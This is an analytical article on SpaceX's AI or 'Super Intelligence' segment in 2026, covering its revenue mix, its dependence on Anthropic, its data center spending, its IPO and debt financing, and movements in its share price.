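SpaceX divides its AI revenue into only two parts. In the third quarter, advertising on X brought in $538 million, and "solutions and infrastructure" brought in the other $7.02 billion. The second part combines chip rental, Cursor, Grok and paid subscriptions to X. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud contracts, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok.

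In the second quarter, SpaceX earned $1.6 billion from its new cloud contracts, which leaves about $0.6 billion for Grok, X subscriptions and everything else under the same heading. The Next Web found that an unnamed "Customer B" in the quarterly filing accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or $1.5 billion. The customer is almost certainly Anthropic, which means that nearly all the revenue from the new cloud contracts came from one company.

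| Source | Estimated third-quarter revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.75 billion | Three months at the full fee |
| Cursor | Up to about $1 billion | Annualized sales of about $4 billion in June; SpaceX owned it for only part of the quarter |
| Grok, X subscriptions and other | $0.6 billion | Same as in the second quarter |
| Google, Reflection AI, other cloud customers and growth in Grok | About $1.7 billion or more | What remains |
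| Advertising on X | $0.54 billion | Reported by SpaceX |

Only the advertising figure comes from SpaceX. The estimate for Anthropic could be somewhat off if SpaceX spreads the discount from the first two months over a longer period, and Cursor's sales may have grown since June. Even so, chip rental probably brought in at least two-thirds of AI revenue. That agrees with a Reuters report, published by KSL as *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, which described the AI segment as closer to a cloud provider than an AI lab.

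By this estimate, Anthropic alone supplied about a quarter of SpaceX's total revenue, under a contract that either side can now end on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left and nobody took over its chips, the AI segment would go from a profit of $0.4 billion a quarter to a loss of more than $3 billion, because the chips would keep losing value. The Primer Desk (2026), an unsigned analysis of the second-quarter accounts, points out that SpaceX's customers can cancel these contracts more easily than SpaceX can cancel the spending commitments behind them.

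### Super Intelligence and its customers

SpaceX still called the segment AI in its August results but had renamed it Super Intelligence by October, without changing what it contains. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to September 30, abbreviates the name to "SI" and refers to the company's "SI products, services, and compute infrastructure". Most of the segment's third-quarter revenue depends on owning Nvidia chips while they are scarce, and none of it depends on AI that is more intelligent than people.

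In an October interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, Craig Moffett of the research firm MoffettNathanson raised a more important question about the segment: whether businesses outside the technology industry will pay for AI products and services. He argued that technology companies can rent chips from one another for a while, but that the AI investment boom will ultimately need this outside money.

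SpaceX has not disclosed enough to show whether it passes this test. EconoTimes noted that the company did not identify its cloud customers' industries or give the share of revenue from outside technology. The three large customers it has named are all AI developers.

A full list of customers would not show whether demand reaches beyond the technology industry either, because that depends on who pays the AI developers. It already does if Anthropic covers its rent with what banks, hospitals and manufacturers pay for Claude. But if Anthropic relies on investors' money, the rent could stop when they stop funding it. Cursor gives SpaceX some customers of its own, but they use it to write software, which is the use of AI closest to the technology industry.

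### Who is paying for the data centers

SpaceX's capital spending reached $19.6 billion in the third quarter, including $16.4 billion for AI. Capital spending exceeded revenue by $5 billion that quarter and totaled about $48 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

The second quarter is the better test of whether Starlink pays for this, because SpaceX's August release gives adjusted EBITDA and capital spending by segment.

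| Billions of dollars, April–June 2026 | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 2.60 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Space | −0.21 | 1.17 | −1.38 |
| AI | 1.15 | 15.83 | −14.68 |
| Total | 3.54 | 18.37 | −14.83 |

In this quarter, Connectivity, which includes Starlink, had $1.2 billion left after paying for its own satellites and equipment. Space used slightly more than that, so the surplus covered most of what the rocket business needed and left nothing for AI.

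Even these figures slightly overstate how well Connectivity would do on its own. The Primer Desk explains that SpaceX launches Starlink satellites for Connectivity at cost. An independent satellite company would also have to pay the launch provider's profit.

By the third quarter, AI was probably generating more cash before capital spending than Starlink. SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA was $8.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). If Connectivity and Space had about the same depreciation and share-based pay as in the second quarter, they contributed roughly $3.7 billion and AI contributed about $5 billion. The rents from Anthropic and others are starting to pay for new data centers, though they cover less than a third of the segment's capital spending.

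Money from the public offering is covering most of the gap between SpaceX's capital spending and the cash from its operations. In the first half of 2026, operations brought in $3.5 billion of cash, while capital spending was $28.5 billion. The $3.5 billion includes a $2.2 billion rise in customer payments for services that SpaceX had not yet delivered. The offering raised $85.7 billion after fees. At the end of June, SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly, such as government bonds.

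New debt has contributed much less so far. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in June at an average interest rate of 5.855 percent, but only about $5 billion of that was new money. The Primer Desk reports that the company used the rest to repay a $20 billion loan from March, which had replaced more expensive debts inherited with xAI and X.

SpaceX's cash fell from $93.5 billion at the end of June to $51.3 billion at the end of September. Capital spending exceeded adjusted EBITDA by about $11 billion that quarter, much less than the $42 billion drop in cash. Some of the difference probably went into marketable securities, which the company lists separately. At a shortfall of $11 billion a quarter, $51 billion would last a little over a year.

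SpaceX is likely to need more debt after that. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that capital spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and that debt will grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The $50.7 billion figure seems to be wrong. It matches SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of 2025, which include unpaid bills and customers' advance payments. Borrowing and finance leases came to $22.9 billion at that time and $39.4 billion by June, so the forecast increase in debt may be even steeper.

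The spending also allows a better estimate of what SpaceX's data centers cost. SpaceX spent $32 billion on AI capital projects in the second and third quarters, while its computing capacity rose from 1.0 to 1.7 gigawatts. That is $46 million per added megawatt, which is within the usual industry range and more than twice the $20 million implied by spending up to March. Some of the money was for capacity that is not yet running, but SpaceX's data centers no longer look exceptionally cheap to build once the chips are included.

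### What SpaceX has reported about orbit

SpaceX has not reported a separate figure for spending on orbital data centers, and its ten-page August release does not mention them. The release describes the expansion of Colossus II and "significant incremental capacity under construction", and attributes AI revenue growth to cloud contracts and subscriptions.

The accounts must include some spending on the orbital plan, since SpaceX has designed AI1 and is developing Starship. The company spent $1.08 billion on research and development in its Space segment in the second quarter, more than the segment's revenue, and said it was investing more in Starship. But Starship also launches Starlink satellites and is meant to fly to the Moon, so an outsider can't tell how much of its cost to assign to AI. The AI segment's $2.18 billion of research includes training Grok, so an outsider can't tell how much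 of that went to the orbital plan either.

The October filing begins with a long list of plans that may not work out. SpaceX names data center construction, power, GPUs, Terafab and Starlink Mobile, but not orbital data centers, although its broad phrase about "environments that have never been accessed or economized before" may cover them. The list is a legal formality and therefore weak evidence, but its emphasis differs noticeably from that of the prospectus.

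Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) reports that in August Musk planned to launch data centers into space in 2027, a year before the earliest date SpaceX had given investors. He also said that SpaceX would have up to 10 gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that would have to be on the ground, where SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter, as much as about 2,500 AI1 satellites would provide.

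### The share price

SpaceX's shares rose by more than half in the days after the offering, lost about half their value by the start of August, and were slightly above the offering price in mid-November.

| Date in 2026 | Price | |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | $135.00 | Offering price |
| June 12 | $160.95 | First day's close |
| Later in June | $211 | Peak |
| August 4 | $125.33 | Close before the second-quarter results |
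| August 5 | $108.27 | Close after them |
| October 20 | About $148 | Before the third-quarter results |
| November 12 | $139.94 | |

The first-day close comes from Stock Analysis' *SpaceX Income Statement* (2026). Michigan Public pointed to the small supply of shares, which probably helps explain the June peak. Fortune (2026) attributed the fall over the following weeks to worries about heavy spending and slow returns, which hurt technology shares generally. SpaceX's business did not become 50% more valuable in June or collapse in July.

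The fall on August 5 had a clearer cause. SpaceX had beaten forecasts for revenue and profit, but its capital spending was $18.4 billion, well above the roughly $13 billion analysts had expected. SiliconANGLE attributed the fall to that spending. The extra $5 billion was for data centers that already had customers, so investors who sold over it may be hard to persuade to finance satellites that have no customers.

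The next test came on August 6, when the first lock-up, which kept insiders from selling, ended. About 911.5 million more shares became available for sale, more than in the entire public offering. Many investors feared a wave of selling, but Patra and Kapadia (2026) found in *SpaceX postQ* that the shares rebounded. About 900 million more were due to become available after the third-quarter results. Together, these releases would have nearly quadrupled the number of shares that could trade, yet the price was still about $140 in November. A shortage of tradable shares therefore does not explain the valuation by itself, although insiders who are allowed to sell do not always do so.

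The longest standard lock-up is 180 days. Counted from June 11, it ends on December 8, so the share price in early December does not yet reflect any sales made after the lock-up ends. Musk's shares remain locked up until 2027.

Talk of a merger with Tesla, Musk's electric car company, has also made SpaceX's share price harder to interpret. SpaceX confirmed in its October filing that it was evaluating "a potential combination with Tesla, Inc." It warned that it did not know whether discussions would continue or lead to an agreement, which implies that some discussions had taken place. Rogers (2026), in *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*, told financial advisers to watch the merger talk as well as the next Starship launch.

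SpaceX and Tesla already work together on Terafab and Macrohard, so a merger would make some operational sense. But Musk runs both companies, which was also the main problem with the xAI deal. Until the terms are known, anyone who buys SpaceX shares also takes a risk on how many SpaceX shares Tesla's shareholders would receive.

At $139.94 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.9 trillion, based on the 13.58 billion shares outstanding in mid-October. Morgan Stanley values Starlink and launches at nearly that much, while Morningstar values them at far less, so the price is consistent with very different beliefs about orbital data centers.

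A price change on a day when the only news was about the orbital plan would be more informative. It would still measure investors' opinions, and investors know no more than SpaceX's engineers about whether a radiator will last five years or a Starship can fly a hundred times.

The share price affects whether SpaceX can afford to try. Morgan Stanley expects the company to need $84 billion a year. To raise all of that by selling shares, SpaceX would have to sell about 600 million shares a year at $140 each. At Morningstar's valuation of $63, it would have to sell more than 1.3 billion a year, or about a tenth of the company.
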